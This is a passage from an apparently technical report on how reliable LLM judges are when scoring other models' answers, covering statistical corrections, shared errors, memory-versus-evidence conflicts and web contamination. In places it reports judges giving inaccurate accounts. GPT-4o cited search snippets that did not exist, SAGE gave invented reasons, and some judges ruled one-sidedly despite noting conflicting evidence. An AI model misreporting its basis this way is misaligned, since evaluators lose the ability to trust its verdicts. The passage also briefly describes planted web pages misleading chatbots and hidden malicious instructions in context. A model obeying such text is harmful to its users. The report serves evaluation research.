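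With this correction, Qwen3-8B's coverage of its own answers at the 20% error limit fell from 82% to 5% on NQ-Open and from 74% to 30% on HotpotQA, but only to 93% on TriviaQA, and it stayed at 100% on PopQA. The team argues that the correction is much too strict, because neighbouring thresholds keep nearly the same verdicts, and that the true figure is closer to the uncorrected one. The average error rate on the test halves stayed within the limit in every configuration, which supports their argument.

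Still, the guarantee requires that no more than 5% of calibrations produce thresholds whose error rate exceeds the limit, even if the average is below it. At the 20% limit, the average error rate was often 18% and varied by 1 to 2 points between splits, so some splits probably exceeded 20%, though chance variation in the test halves would account for part of that. An evaluator can avoid most of the penalty from the correction by choosing the thresholds on one part of the labelled sample and computing the bound for that single pair on the rest.

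Even with a valid limit, an evaluator knows little about the bias in a score, because the bias depends on the balance between false accepts and false rejects. Shared errors push that balance towards false accepts, so an evaluator worried about them should apply a separate limit to false accepts.

Abstentions can also bias the score. In an invented example, the judge rules on 82% of a subject's answers, of which 70% are right, and abstains on the other 18%, of which 40% are right. The subject's true accuracy is 64.6%, but it scores 70% if the evaluator leaves out the abstentions. Having a person judge those answers avoids this bias. Sending them to a stronger judge is cheaper, but *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) describes such arrangements as limited, citing Rao and Callison-Burch's finding that different kinds of judges err on the same items.

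### From ordinary items to ambiguous ones

The calibration items must come from the same source as the items the judge will later label. The team states that any change in the task, the subject or the judge requires a new calibration. An evaluator who calibrates on a whole benchmark but uses the judge only on the ambiguous ones breaks this rule.

In the invented benchmark described earlier, 2.8% of all marks were wrong, which would meet a 5% limit, but the judge was wrong on 17.5% of the ambiguous items.

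*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) tested what happens when the calibration and test items differ in difficulty. With a 10% error limit, a threshold calibrated on easy items kept all the easy items, with an error rate of 0.8%, but no hard ones. A threshold calibrated on hard items kept no items of either kind, because the models' error rate on hard items was too high for any threshold to meet the limit.

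This makes a mismatch look wasteful but safe, which may be misleading. The experiment defined hard items by the model's own uncertainty, so a threshold on uncertainty excluded them almost automatically, as the paper acknowledges. But a judge can be confident about an ambiguous item, such as the opening date of the Royal Liverpool Hospital, because it has noticed only one reading of the question.

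Statisticians can sometimes reweight a calibration sample to resemble the new items. According to *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), this can work when only the mix of items changes. Similar items must have the same chance of each label in both sets, and the calibration sample must include every kind of item in the new set. Ambiguous items are likely to violate the first condition, because the judge will be right less often about them at the same level of confidence.

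The evaluator should therefore calibrate on ambiguous items directly, but people disagree about how to label them. If a second panel would disagree with the first on 15% of the items, a judge as good as the second panel would have a measured error rate of 15% and could not meet a 10% limit, however well it read the evidence. A limit on errors makes sense only for items the labellers can agree on, and the evaluator has to report the rest separately.

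### Correcting the score

An evaluator who needs only a subject's overall accuracy can keep all the verdicts and correct the total. The judge passes a share of the right answers, the *true-accept rate*, and a share of the wrong ones, the *false-accept rate*. The share of all answers that it passes is then

accepted share = accuracy × true-accept rate + (1 − accuracy) × false-accept rate

Solving for accuracy gives

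accuracy = (accepted share − false-accept rate) / (true-accept rate − false-accept rate)

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng et al., 2025) applies it to model judges and adds a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty in the two rates.

If a judge with a true-accept rate of 0.95 and a false-accept rate of 0.20 passes 74% of a subject's answers, the subject's accuracy is (0.74 − 0.20) / (0.95 − 0.20), or 0.72. The raw score is therefore 2 points too high. For a subject with an accuracy above 80%, the same judge would give a raw score that is too low, because it would fail more right answers than it passed wrong ones. So a judge can overrate weak models and underrate strong ones, as judges did in *Correlated Errors*, even if its error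 rates are the same for every subject.

The correction is unbiased if the evaluator knows the two rates, but estimating those rates requires human labels. With 1,000 judged answers and another 200 labelled by people, the 95% interval around 0.72 is about 6 points either way. Averaging the 200 human labels alone would give an interval about as wide.

Lee and colleagues found something similar when they tested seven real judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two responses is better. For the same number of human labels, none of the judges gave a more precise estimate than the labels alone, although stronger judges such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. If a judge is equally accurate on right and wrong answers, their formula implies that it must be correct more than 85% of the time to improve on the labels alone, even with an unlimited supply of judged answers. On an easier benchmark,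 AlpacaEval, GPT-4.1-mini met the condition for an improvement.

### One error rate for every subject

The formula is appealing mainly because an evaluator could measure the judge's error rates once and use them for every new subject. Lee and colleagues show that the correction remains valid when subjects differ in accuracy, as long as the judge's two error rates stay the same. Errors shared by the judge and a subject violate this condition by changing the judge's error rates for that subject.

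Suppose that the subject in the example makes many of the same factual errors as the judge, so that the judge's false-accept rate on its answers is 0.30 instead of 0.20. The subject's accuracy is then (0.74 − 0.30) / (0.95 − 0.30), or 0.68. An evaluator who uses the general rate of 0.20 will report 0.72, which is 4 points too high, and will not be able to detect the mistake from the judge's verdicts.

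Using one false-accept rate for all subjects can make a comparison worse than no correction at all. In the earlier invented example, two subjects each answered 80 of 160 ambiguous items correctly. The judge passed 95% of the right answers from both, but it passed 30% of the first subject's wrong answers and 10% of the second's. Their raw scores on these items were 62.5% and 52.5%. Correcting both with the average false-accept rate of 20% gives 56.7% and 43.3%, so the gap, which should be zero, grows from 10 points to 13.3.

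Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, derives the general result. Let θ be the subject's accuracy, t and f its own true-accept and false-accept rates, and t′ and f′ the rates borrowed from another subject. With large samples, the error in the corrected score is

bias = [θ(t − t′) + (1 − θ)(f − f′)] / (t′ − f′)

The correction divides by *Youden's J*, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that passes right and wrong answers at the same rate. A worse judge has a smaller J, so the correction magnifies any mismatch between subjects more.

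Fiedler tested this on Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, using questions from MMLU-Pro, which has an answer key. In biology, Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen. The table shows the estimated gap in percentage points, with negative numbers where the estimate wrongly favours Qwen.

| Method | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Corrected with Qwen's rates for both subjects | −33.0 | −21.8 |
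| Corrected with each subject's own rates | −0.2 | −6.6 |
| Prediction-powered inference | +14.9 | +13.7 |

Correcting both subjects with Qwen's rates gave the wrong winner by a wide margin, and the 95% intervals excluded zero. Using each subject's own rates removed the false confidence, but the intervals spanned about 100 points because the judges were so poor at telling Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones.

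Mistral Large passed 99% of Qwen's right answers but only 75% of Gemma 3's, while it passed similar shares of their wrong answers (61% and 65%). Shared errors were not the main cause of this bias. The judges saw each subject's reasoning without its final choice, and Gemma 3's reasoning may have been harder to follow. Gemma 4 31B also failed a quarter of Gemma 3's right answers, even though the same developer made both models. An evaluator who looked only for shared errors would have missed the bias.

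A statistical test for differences between subjects may also miss it. In mathematics, the two subjects were almost equally accurate, and the judges' J differed so little between them that chance could explain it. The correction with shared rates still favoured Qwen by 8.9 and 5.7 points, and both intervals excluded zero.

*Prediction-powered inference*, the last method in the table, starts from human labels of the subject's own answers. Suppose people pass 69% of a labelled sample, and the judge passes 75% of the same sample and 74% of the full test. The judge's results suggest that the sample was slightly easier than the full test, so the method lowers the 69% by up to one percentage point. It gives the judge's verdicts less weight when the judge is less reliable. In Fiedler's tests, prediction-powered inference was the most dependable method, although it exaggerated the gap in biology.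 According to Fiedler, *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) also found it more precise than the Rogan–Gladen formula. However, every new subject needs its own human labels.

A new subject model may write in a way that changes how the judge's scores relate to the truth, even if the questions stay the same. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) therefore proposes testing, for each subject, whether the calibrated scores differ from human labels on average. If they do, the evaluator should recalibrate or avoid reporting the subject's level of performance.

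*A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) presents a method that tries to correct the judge for many groups of answers at once. A judge is calibrated if, for example, people prefer 80% of the answers it rates 80% likely to be preferred. *Multicalibration* requires this within each group too, such as the answers from models in the judge's own family. In tests on pairs of responses, the method made the judge more accurate and reduced miscalibration, both for groups the researchers had specified and for groups they had not. But these tests concern people's preferences. An error shared on a few hundred factual questions may be spread across many groups, and the method can learn about it only from labelled examples.

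### Making do with few labels

If every subject needs its own labels, the evaluation has to get more information from each one. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) combines a small set of human labels with a large set of judge verdicts on the same subject's answers. It uses *maximum likelihood estimation* to find the accuracy and the two judge error rates that together make all the observed labels most probable. With few human labels, this can produce implausible error rates, so the method restricts each rate to a range that the labels support.

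Suppose people have identified 20 wrong answers and the judge failed 16 of them. The 75% range for the share of wrong answers that the judge fails is about 0.67 to 0.87, or a false-accept rate of 0.13 to 0.33. The range narrows as people label more answers.

In tests on detecting toxic comments and unsafe responses, the method reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with existing methods, roughly what 10% more labels would achieve. A second version groups the answers by the judge's confidence and estimates error rates separately for each group. It reduced the error by up to about 30%, with the largest gains when there were few human labels.

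The restriction can bias the estimate if the range is wrong. The team proves that fixing the judge's error rates at incorrect values creates a bias that no amount of data removes. If the evaluated model is usually right, the most damaging mistake is to misestimate how often the judge rejects correct answers. If the model is usually wrong, the most damaging mistake is to misestimate how often the judge accepts wrong answers, a rate that shared errors raise.

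Shen and colleagues avoid much of this danger by taking the ranges from the subject's own labelled answers. They suggest that future work could transfer information about a judge from tasks with many labels to tasks with few. If an evaluator borrowed a range of 0.10 to 0.25 for a subject whose false-accept rate is 0.30, the range would keep the method from finding the true value. Grouping answers by confidence would not expose the problem either, because the judge's confidence may be just as high for an error it shares with the subject as for a fact.

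## Whether judges follow evidence that contradicts what they remember

A judge can read a population table that ranks India first and still mark the answer "China" correct because it relies on memory. This would violate the first of the three conditions that the case for search depends on. In the formula for false accepts, *u* is the probability that this happens.

*Judging Against the Reference* provides the most direct test. It gave each judge a written reference answer that contradicted what the judge remembered, and used no search engine.

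### Swapping the reference answer

The team took about 1,000 questions each from NQ-Open, PopQA and the science dataset SciQ, and 452 from FreshQA. They replaced each correct reference answer with a false one. For example, Gianluigi Buffon is the correct answer to a question about who won the award for best goalkeeper at the 2006 football World Cup. For a *random swap*, the team used another answer of the same type from the dataset, in this case Joyce John II, who was not a footballer. For a *plausible swap*, they used a believable mistake written by GPT-5, in this case the goalkeeper Jens Lehmann.

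GPT-4o then wrote two answers to each question, one giving the original name and one the swapped name. Each judge graded both answers against both references, for four pairings per question.

| Reference shown | Answer graded | Right verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Buffon | Buffon | Correct |
| Buffon | Lehmann | Incorrect |
| Lehmann | Lehmann | Correct |
| Lehmann | Buffon | Incorrect |

The judge had to grade against the reference, whether or not it was true. The third pairing imitates an up-to-date subject graded by a judge with an outdated memory. The last imitates a shared error, because the subject's answer matches the judge's memory and the evidence contradicts both.

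The team measured how much accuracy each of thirteen judges from the GPT, Llama and Qwen families lost when the reference changed. On SciQ with random swaps, GPT-4o fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, a loss of 48.7 points. Qwen-3-30B lost 49.3 points. Its reasoning version, which works through a problem before answering, lost 13.8, and GPT-5 lost only 2.3. Plausible swaps usually reduced accuracy less. With these, GPT-4o lost 22.0 points on SciQ and between 8.4 and 13.0 on the other datasets.

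### False rejects and false accepts

The loss in accuracy combines two errors with very different consequences for an evaluator. The table separates them for SciQ. "Match failed" is the share of answers that agreed with the swapped reference but that the judge marked incorrect. "Original passed" is the share of original answers that the judge accepted against the swapped reference.

| Judge | Random swap: match failed | Random swap: original passed | Plausible swap: match failed | Plausible swap: original passed |
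|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86.0% | 14.5% | 39.5% | 6.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 52.9% | 76.9% | 2.7% | 59.2% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 85.3% | 16.1% | 18.2% | 36.6% |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning | 5.6% | 25.4% | 2.8% | 5.8% |
| GPT-5 | 1.2% | 8.2% | 0.2% | 3.6% |

The team attributes the losses to judges relying too heavily on memory, but this only partly explains GPT-4o's results. A judge that ruled from memory alone would pass nearly every original answer, but GPT-4o passed only 14.5% of them under random swaps. It marked almost everything incorrect, as if it required both the reference and its own memory to support an answer. This behaviour produces many false rejects but blocks most shared errors.

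Qwen-2.5-72B behaved more as if it were grading from memory. Even when a plausible wrong answer replaced the true reference, it passed 59.2% of the original answers. Some of this was general leniency, since it also passed 30.6% of the plausible wrong answers when the reference was correct.

The reasoning version of Qwen-3-30B tended to accept an answer that matched either the reference or its own memory. It lost much less accuracy overall under random swaps than the ordinary version, but it accepted more of the original answers (25.4% against 16.1%). The ordinary and reasoning versions of the small Qwen-3-4B lost similar amounts of accuracy (44.3 and 40.0 points), but the ordinary version accepted 8.8% of the original answers and the reasoning version accepted 76.0%. An evaluator who chose between these two by overall accuracy would pick the reasoning version, which is far more prone to shared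 errors.

GPT-5's results allow a rough estimate of *u*. With plausible swaps, it passed 3.6% of the original answers on SciQ and between 0.7% and 3.0% on the other datasets. Its own answer had differed from the original reference on 10% of SciQ questions and 35% of NQ-Open questions, so not all of the original answers matched its memory. Dividing the pass rates by the share that did match still keeps *u* below 5%, compared with the 10% assumed in the invented example in the case for search.

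In these tests, though, the judge's memory is usually right and the reference is wrong, which is the reverse of a real shared error. A true belief fits with the other facts a model has learned, so it may be harder to override than a false one. If so, these tests overstate how often judges would disregard a correct page.

### What makes a judge resist

The team ran a control to check that conflict with memory caused the losses. They asked each judge the questions directly, kept those on which its answer differed from the original reference, and used that answer as the swapped reference. For example, the original reference for a question about a word for the separation of church and state was "separationism", and GPT-4o's answer, "secularism", replaced it. On NQ-Open, the gap in accuracy between original and swapped references almost vanished. The team concludes that judges can follow the grading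 instructions and fail only when the reference contradicts their stored knowledge.

The control also suggests, though the team does not discuss this, that judges will defer to a real reference answer that contradicts them, at least where their belief is weak. On these questions, the original reference contradicted the judge's answer. If judges generally favoured their memory, they should have graded worse against the original reference than against their own answer, but they did about equally well with both. Some of the contradictions may have been slight, however, as with the two words for the separation of church and state.

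Every judge lost more accuracy when the team replaced people's names with famous ones than with obscure ones. The replacements came from the 50 most viewed and 50 least viewed people in PopQA, measured by visits to their Wikipedia pages. In the goalkeeper question, Buffon became either Elizabeth II or the little-known Izumi Iimura. A judge has learned enough about Elizabeth II to rule her out as a World Cup goalkeeper, but it may have learned nothing that rules out Iimura.

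Judges also resisted less on questions about fast-changing facts. FreshQA labels its questions by how often their answers change, and losses were low for fast-changing facts and higher for permanent ones. This helps evaluators who use search to replace outdated labels, because judges seem to follow contradicting evidence most readily on the facts that most often need correcting. However, judges may resist correction of old misconceptions as much as they do for permanent facts.

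### Whether stronger judges do better

According to the team, using a larger judge does not solve the problem. Within a model family, the larger version sometimes did worse. On NQ-Open with random swaps, Qwen-2.5-32B lost 30.4 points, while the 7B version lost 23.7. A larger model remembers more, so a false reference is more likely to conflict with what it remembers.

But GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any dataset with either kind of swap, which is hard to reconcile with the team's description of the failure as a fundamental limitation of current judges. The results support the narrower claim that adding parameters doesn't help by itself. GPT-5 was also trained to reason, unlike GPT-4o, and the two versions of Qwen-3-30B suggest that such training matters a good deal, at least for larger models.

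GPT-5 wrote the plausible swaps, which might have given it an advantage. But the team kept only those that all thirteen judges had identified as wrong answers, and GPT-5 also did well on the random swaps, which it did not write. Any such advantage therefore probably explains little of its lead.

Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step did not reproduce GPT-5's success. With plausible swaps, reasoning reduced the loss from 10.9 to 2.3 points on PopQA and from 22.0 to 17.8 on SciQ. With random swaps on SciQ, the loss grew from 48.7 to 66.2 points. The team read 50 cases in which reasoning had turned a correct verdict into a wrong one under random swaps, and in all 50 the judge had used its own knowledge to argue against the reference. In one, the reference named the actor Bing Russell as Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*. GPT-4o reasoned that the enemy was Shere Khan and marked an answer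 wrong even though it matched the reference.

It is hard to call that a mistake in any ordinary sense, because a person who saw such a reference would suspect a typing error. A search result that named the wrong character would rarely be so absurd, and it would come with a title, a source and surrounding text.

### Credible passages and absurd ones

*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares two earlier question-answering experiments that produced very different estimates of how often models prefer their memory. In a 2021 study by Longpre and colleagues, which swapped names inside a passage, models kept to their memory 47% of the time. In a 2024 study by Xie and colleagues, which used fluent passages written to support the contrary answer, models followed the passage 96% of the time. *Three Regimes* attributes the difference to the quality of the evidence.

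Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, directly varied the plausibility of contradictory evidence and included GPT-5.2, a newer model than any in the swapped-reference test. They began with questions for which documents give contradictory answers and established which answer each model believed. One question was about the most common occupation in the village of Kodimunai, which one text gives as fishing, while another lists information technology, medicine and trading. They then gave each model a passage that agreed with its belief, a credible passage that contradicted it, or a contradictory passage that GPT-4o had rewritten to be implausible.

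GPT-5.2's accuracy fell most in a task that instructed it to ignore the passage and answer from its own knowledge. It scored 89.2% when the passage agreed with that knowledge, 71.8% when an implausible passage contradicted it, and 33.7% when a credible one did. The 55.5-point fall occurred because GPT-5.2 followed the credible passage, so it is evidence that a plausible text can displace a model's memory, even against instructions. The case for giving judges search depends on this.

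In the other task, which told models to answer only from the passage, GPT-5.2 was about 31 points less accurate with implausible passages than with agreeing ones. This resembles the older judges' trouble with random swaps, but it fits less easily with the result for GPT-5, which lost only 2.3 points on random swaps in SciQ. However, a judge with a reference answer only has to compare two statements, while GPT-5.2 had to work out an answer from an implausible passage with its own belief among the options.

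Qwen2.5-14B, one of the smaller models, was told to use only the passage it was given. It was right 87.4% of the time when the passage agreed with its belief, 70.2% when a credible passage contradicted it, and 41.6% when the passage was implausible. When the credible contradictory passage also explained why its answer was correct, accuracy rose to 85.5%. A search judge that reads a few lines of a snippet may therefore fail to follow a correction that it would follow if it read the full page.

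All these tests concern models answering questions. Sun and colleagues also tested GPT-4o as a judge on 50 free-form answers. Its average kappa with the human annotators was 0.79, and the annotators' kappa with each other was 0.90. With so few answers, that difference could be due to chance. In one disagreement, the model being evaluated had faithfully repeated a passage that recommended motor oil for toothache. The reference answer said only that a toothache can be treated at home, and the prompt told the judge not to check facts, but GPT-4o failed the answer because it judged it harmful.

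Sun and colleagues cite GPT-5.2's 55.5-point fall to suggest that this bias may be worse in stronger judges. The fall doesn't support that suggestion, because it came from trusting a passage too much, whereas the judge's bias comes from trusting a passage too little.

Judges face one difficulty that most answering models do not. Sun and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Kortukov and colleagues in which a model was more likely to keep a wrong belief if the wrong answer appeared anywhere in the text it was given. When a judge shares an error with the model under evaluation, its input always contains the wrong answer, because that is the answer it has to grade. The swapped-reference test includes this effect, which makes GPT-5's low rate of false accepts more convincing.

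### When the evidence settles nothing

In all the tests above, the judge had a text that clearly supported one answer. Searches often return weaker evidence, as they did in some of the 100 SAGE errors that Badshah and colleagues reviewed. The table gives their published example of each cause of error.

| Cause | Share of disagreements | Published example |
|---|---|---|
| Bad reasoning about accurate evidence | 32% | Marconi and the first wireless message |
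| Misunderstood question | 23% | Opening date of the Royal Liverpool Hospital |
| Incomplete evidence | 15% | Donnie Yen's tournament wins |
| Invented reasons when evidence was inconclusive | 13% | An actress from the series *Roseanne* |
| Conflicting evidence | 7% | Number of members in the band Lush |

These shares are percentages of SAGE's errors, not of all its verdicts, and they add up to only 90%. If the judge disagreed with people on 15% of answers, for example, invented reasons would affect about 2% of its verdicts.

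None of the categories clearly shows a judge overriding evidence with what it remembers. The 32% may include such cases, because a judge that relies on memory over the evidence can still write a justification that looks like careless reading. The 32% may equally consist of genuine misreadings, including ones the model under evaluation would share.

The 13% of cases in which the judge fell back on its memory matter most to anyone with ambiguous labels, because evidence is most often inconclusive for ambiguous items. Suppose that searches fail to settle 5% of ordinary questions and 40% of ambiguous ones, and that the judge is equally likely to fall back on memory after either kind of failure. It would then rely on memory for eight times as large a share of the ambiguous questions, and a test on ordinary questions would barely detect the problem.

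SAGE's prompt makes this worse by letting a judge pass an answer that the evidence doesn't settle if the judge is confident the answer is correct. A judge without that belief would fail the same answer, so the rule favors models under evaluation whose mistakes more closely match the judge's.

The published examples give little indication of how often this happened. The question for the *Roseanne* example was which star of that series appeared in the film *Scream 2*. The subject answered Sarah Michelle Gellar, but the search results clearly named Laurie Metcalf, so the evidence was conclusive. According to the paper's commentary, SAGE accepted Gellar, but the recorded verdict is "False". The Marconi and Lush examples contain the same contradiction, so it is unclear how many of the errors in these categories are false accepts and how many are false rejects.

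### Tying the verdict to a passage

The simplest safeguard is to tell the judge to ignore outside knowledge. *Judging Against the Reference* tested this on GPT-4o with an instruction to grade only by the reference and not override it with personal beliefs. On SciQ, the instruction reduced the loss from 48.7 to 34.1 points with random swaps, but only from 22.0 to 20.2 with plausible ones. Worked examples that included swapped references did not help on SciQ, and they slightly increased the loss from plausible swaps, to 26.6 points. GPT-5 did far better with the standard prompt than GPT-4o did with any of these prompts, so changing the judge will probably help more than changing its instructions.

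Repeating the evidence is another low-effort option. Sun and colleagues found that showing a passage several times made models rely on it more, about as much as adding a carefully written explanation did. But repetition increases reliance on a passage just as much when the passage is wrong. They also warn that forcing a model to follow its context exposes it to malicious instructions hidden in the text.

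A stricter design makes the judge show which passage decided the matter:

1. The judge copies the sentence that supports or contradicts the answer, with its web address.
2. The program checks that the sentence really appears in the saved search results.
3. The judge states whether the sentence settles the question as asked.
4. If there is no such sentence, or good sources conflict, the program records "undecidable" and a person takes over.

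The model under evaluation had answered that Donnie Yen won a wushu tournament several times, and the search found nothing about it. SAGE returned "False", a false reject. Under the stricter design, the judge would have no sentence to copy, so the item would go to a person. In the *Roseanne* example, the judge could copy the sentence that names Laurie Metcalf and fail the answer.

Based on SAGE's error categories, this design could turn at most about 35 of the 100 errors into abstentions: the 15 with incomplete evidence, the 13 with invented reasons and the 7 with conflicting evidence. It would do little for the 55 in which the judge misunderstood the question or reasoned badly, because the judge could usually find a genuine sentence to quote, such as the true statement that the hospital opened in 2022. The design would also turn some correct verdicts into abstentions, but we can't estimate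 how many from SAGE's analysis because it covers only errors.

Allowing judges to abstain does not ensure that they do so when the evidence conflicts. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) tested judges, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Small 4, that could return a verdict favouring neither side, and found that they used this option too rarely. In one condition, a judge listed the evidence for and against a claim and then ruled with that list in front of it. Judges still sometimes gave a one-sided verdict when their own list showed evidence on both sides. When asked separately whether the evidence pointed both ways, they gave answers that closely matched their lists, so they had apparently noticed the conflict but ruled as if it were absent.

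This is a reason to let the program apply the rule in the fourth step. If the judge's list has substantial evidence on both sides, the program can record "undecidable" regardless of the judge's verdict. The method still depends on how the judge sorts the evidence, a limitation that *Cherry-pick Override* acknowledges in its own measure. If the judge classifies a contradictory passage as irrelevant, the list will be one-sided and the program will accept the judge's verdict.

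## Errors that come from the web evidence itself

A judge can quote a real page accurately, follow it faithfully and still accept a wrong answer because the page is wrong. In the formula for false accepts, *w* is the chance that the retrieved pages repeat the subject's mistake. Once a judge reliably follows what it reads, *w* accounts for much of the remaining risk of a false accept.

The share of wrong answers that the judge passes, *w*, also depends on how the subject finds its answers. Suppose an evaluator asks 1,000 questions, and the judge's search engine returns misleading pages for 20 of them. One subject answers from memory and gets 100 wrong, and 12 of those wrong answers match the misleading pages. A judge that always follows the pages passes those 12, so *w* is 12%. A second subject uses the same search engine as the judge. It gets only 30 wrong, but 18 of those answers come from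 the misleading pages, so *w* is 60%.

The judge also marks correct answers wrong when they contradict the web pages it finds, which affects 8 answers from the first subject and 2 from the second. The first subject scores 90.4%, compared with a true accuracy of 90%, and the second scores 98.6%, compared with 97%. Search makes the second subject more accurate, but the judge's own search can't catch most of that subject's remaining mistakes.

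### Four routes to the same mistake

The model under evaluation may have learned a falsehood in training from the same pages that the judge now retrieves. The nearest documented case is bixonimania, a disease that researchers invented and described in preprints. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether AI Knew It Was Fake*, language models, including Microsoft's Copilot in April 2024, then began to refer to it. But Copilot can search the web, so it may have found the preprints instead of learning them in training. It seems that nobody has published a case that traces one falsehood from a training page to both a model's memory and a judge's search results. The preprint server has since removed both preprints, so a judge searching today may do better than a model that learned from the old pages.

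If the subject also searches the web, it may read the same wrong page as the judge. In February 2026, the BBC reporter Thomas Germain tested how easily a page could mislead chatbots. According to Gizmodo's *You Can 'Hack' ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything*, he posted a page on his own website about which technology journalists are best at eating hot dogs. Futurism reports that less than 24 hours later, ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews were repeating his claims about himself, but Claude was not. If ChatGPT had been the subject and Gemini the judge, the false answer would probably have passed, even though different companies built them. Germain chose a topic that almost nobody else had written about, so the test doesn't show how often this happens on ordinary questions.

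There seems to be no published measurement of how often a subject and its judge read the same pages. The overlap is probably large when both search the same question on the same engine, since the repeated searches for *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* still returned almost two thirds of the same pages after three months. The risk also varies with how often the subject searches. When Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave the same 1,000 prompts to several models in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, GPT-5.3 searched the web on 14% of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 83%.

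A language model may also have written the page. Druck and Smith (*RAG Collapse*, 2026) ran GPTZero, a detector of machine-written text, on the pages that ChatGPT cited for about 1,000 questions. GPTZero classed 38.9% of the pages as wholly or partly machine-written in January 2026 and 42.7% in June. Most of the questions asked for comparisons of products, places or people, but for the more general questions the June share was 27.5%.

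Druck and Smith then tested how models treat pages based on their own answers. GPT-5.2 Chat answered a question from a set of references, and a model expanded one of the answers into an article. The article replaced one of the references, and GPT-5.2 Chat answered again. It cited articles based on its own answers 38.9% of the time, compared with 9.4% for other machine-written pages and 7.4% for pages written by people. Among pages that GPT-5.2 had given top marks for directness, organisation and relevance, the rates were 38.2% for articles based on GPT-5.2 Chat's own answers and 13.3% for the other pages.

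Druck and Smith take this as a sign that models prefer their own work, but can't tell whether style or content causes the preference. Another explanation is that the article already combined points from several references, so it would support more of any new answer. The questions also had no single right answer, so the experiment measured influence, not error. Still, if a subject's wrong answer becomes a web page, a judge based on the same model may give that page too much weight.

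Finally, many pages may copy one wrong source. If a source has a 20% chance of making a given mistake, three independent sources will all make it 0.8% of the time, but three copies of one source will all make it 20% of the time. For example, *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease* reports that three researchers in India cited the hoax preprints as legitimate in a paper in *Cureus*, a peer-reviewed journal, which later retracted it. Before the retraction, a judge could have found the preprints and a journal article in agreement, though all of them came from one hoax.

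Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, simulated copying on a larger scale. They collected ten Google results for each of 1,000 questions, and GPT-5-nano wrote 20 new articles per question by combining some of those results. The new articles made up two thirds of the available pages but about 80% of the ten highest-ranked ones. Answers based on the top pages stayed between 68% and 70% accurate. An evaluator who tracked only accuracy would not notice that about eight of the ten pages were rewrites of others.

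Accuracy held up partly because the rewrites contained the correct answer more often than the originals (67% against 52%). Copying is therefore not harmful on average. It is risky when the originals share a mistake, but the experiment did not examine those questions separately.

### Leaked benchmark answers

Copies of benchmark answer keys are also on the web. A judge that finds one may treat it as independent evidence for a doubtful label, when it is only a copy of that label. For instance, a judge that searched for the exact wording of SelfAware's population question might find a copy of the outdated key and mark the answer "China" as correct.

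*Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models answering medical exam questions retrieve a page that contains both the question and its answer. It mainly tested Tongyi DeepResearch, an open model that searches in several rounds. On MedMCQA, a benchmark of Indian medical entrance exams, the model retrieved such a page for about 24% of the questions. Its provisional answers were correct 19% of the time just before it found the page and 79% of the time one round later. Its final answers to these questions matched the key about 95% of the time, compared with 87% for the whole test.

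In one case, the model found the answer to a question on Chegg, a homework-help site, and adopted it, abandoning its own reasoning. It would presumably adopt wrong leaked answers too, but Wang and colleagues did not check the leaked labels for mistakes, and they tested question-answering models rather than judges. No published study seems to have measured whether judges repeat faulty leaked labels.

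Leaks also make a judge's accuracy harder to measure. If the judge finds an answer key online and the evaluator scores it against that same key, the leak raises its apparent accuracy. SAGE's human raters worked from the answer keys of public benchmarks, so leaks could account for some of SAGE's agreement with the raters.

Exposure depends heavily on where a system searches. On 100 questions from MedQA, another medical benchmark, Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both question and answer for 60, Step Deep Research for 9 and Valyu Deep Research for none. Valyu seems to search curated collections such as PubMed, a database of medical papers, instead of the open web. When the questions came from PubMed articles, its exposure rate was 78%. Such exposure is a problem for testing a model's reasoning but much less of one for using a judge, because the article behind a question is real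 evidence about the answer, whereas a leaked key records only what an annotator decided.

### When search replaces doubt with error

Accurate web pages can still mislead a judge. In *Fact-checking AI-generated news reports*, Yao, Sun and Xue (2025) had GPT-4o write 47 news stories from prompts containing deliberate falsehoods, such as the wrong date for a tennis final. They split the stories into 697 claims and checked each one by hand. GPT-4o then judged each claim twice, first from memory and then with up to five Google results.

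| GPT-4o's verdict | True claims, no search | True claims, with search | False claims, no search | False claims, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 143 | 112 | 206 | 381 |
| Wrong | 4 | 24 | 29 | 68 |
| None | 18 | 29 | 297 | 83 |

Search cut the share of claims without a verdict from 45% to 16% and raised the share with a correct verdict from 50% to 71%. But the share with a wrong verdict also rose, from 4.7% to 13%. With search, GPT-4o passed 68 false claims, up from 29, and failed 24 true ones, up from 4.

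Some of that increase reflects the larger number of verdicts. Of the false claims on which GPT-4o ruled, it passed 12% without search and 15% with it, which is only a small change. Of the true claims on which it ruled, the share it failed rose from 3% to 18% with search, and it also gave 31 fewer correct verdicts on true claims. Search therefore did harm mainly by making GPT-4o reject true claims, which is the opposite of sharing the evaluated model's error and accepting a false claim.

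Yao and colleagues attribute 55 of the 92 wrong verdicts to irrelevant search results, 27 to bad reasoning and 10 to searches that returned nothing. Searches returned nothing for 114 claims, and GPT-4o still gave a verdict on 74 of them. In one case, it wrote that "the provided snippets" showed that the basketball player Paul George had announced his retirement, although there were no snippets. It was right on 64 of the 74, but about three quarters of all the claims were false, so a judge that answers "false" whenever it finds nothing will often be right.

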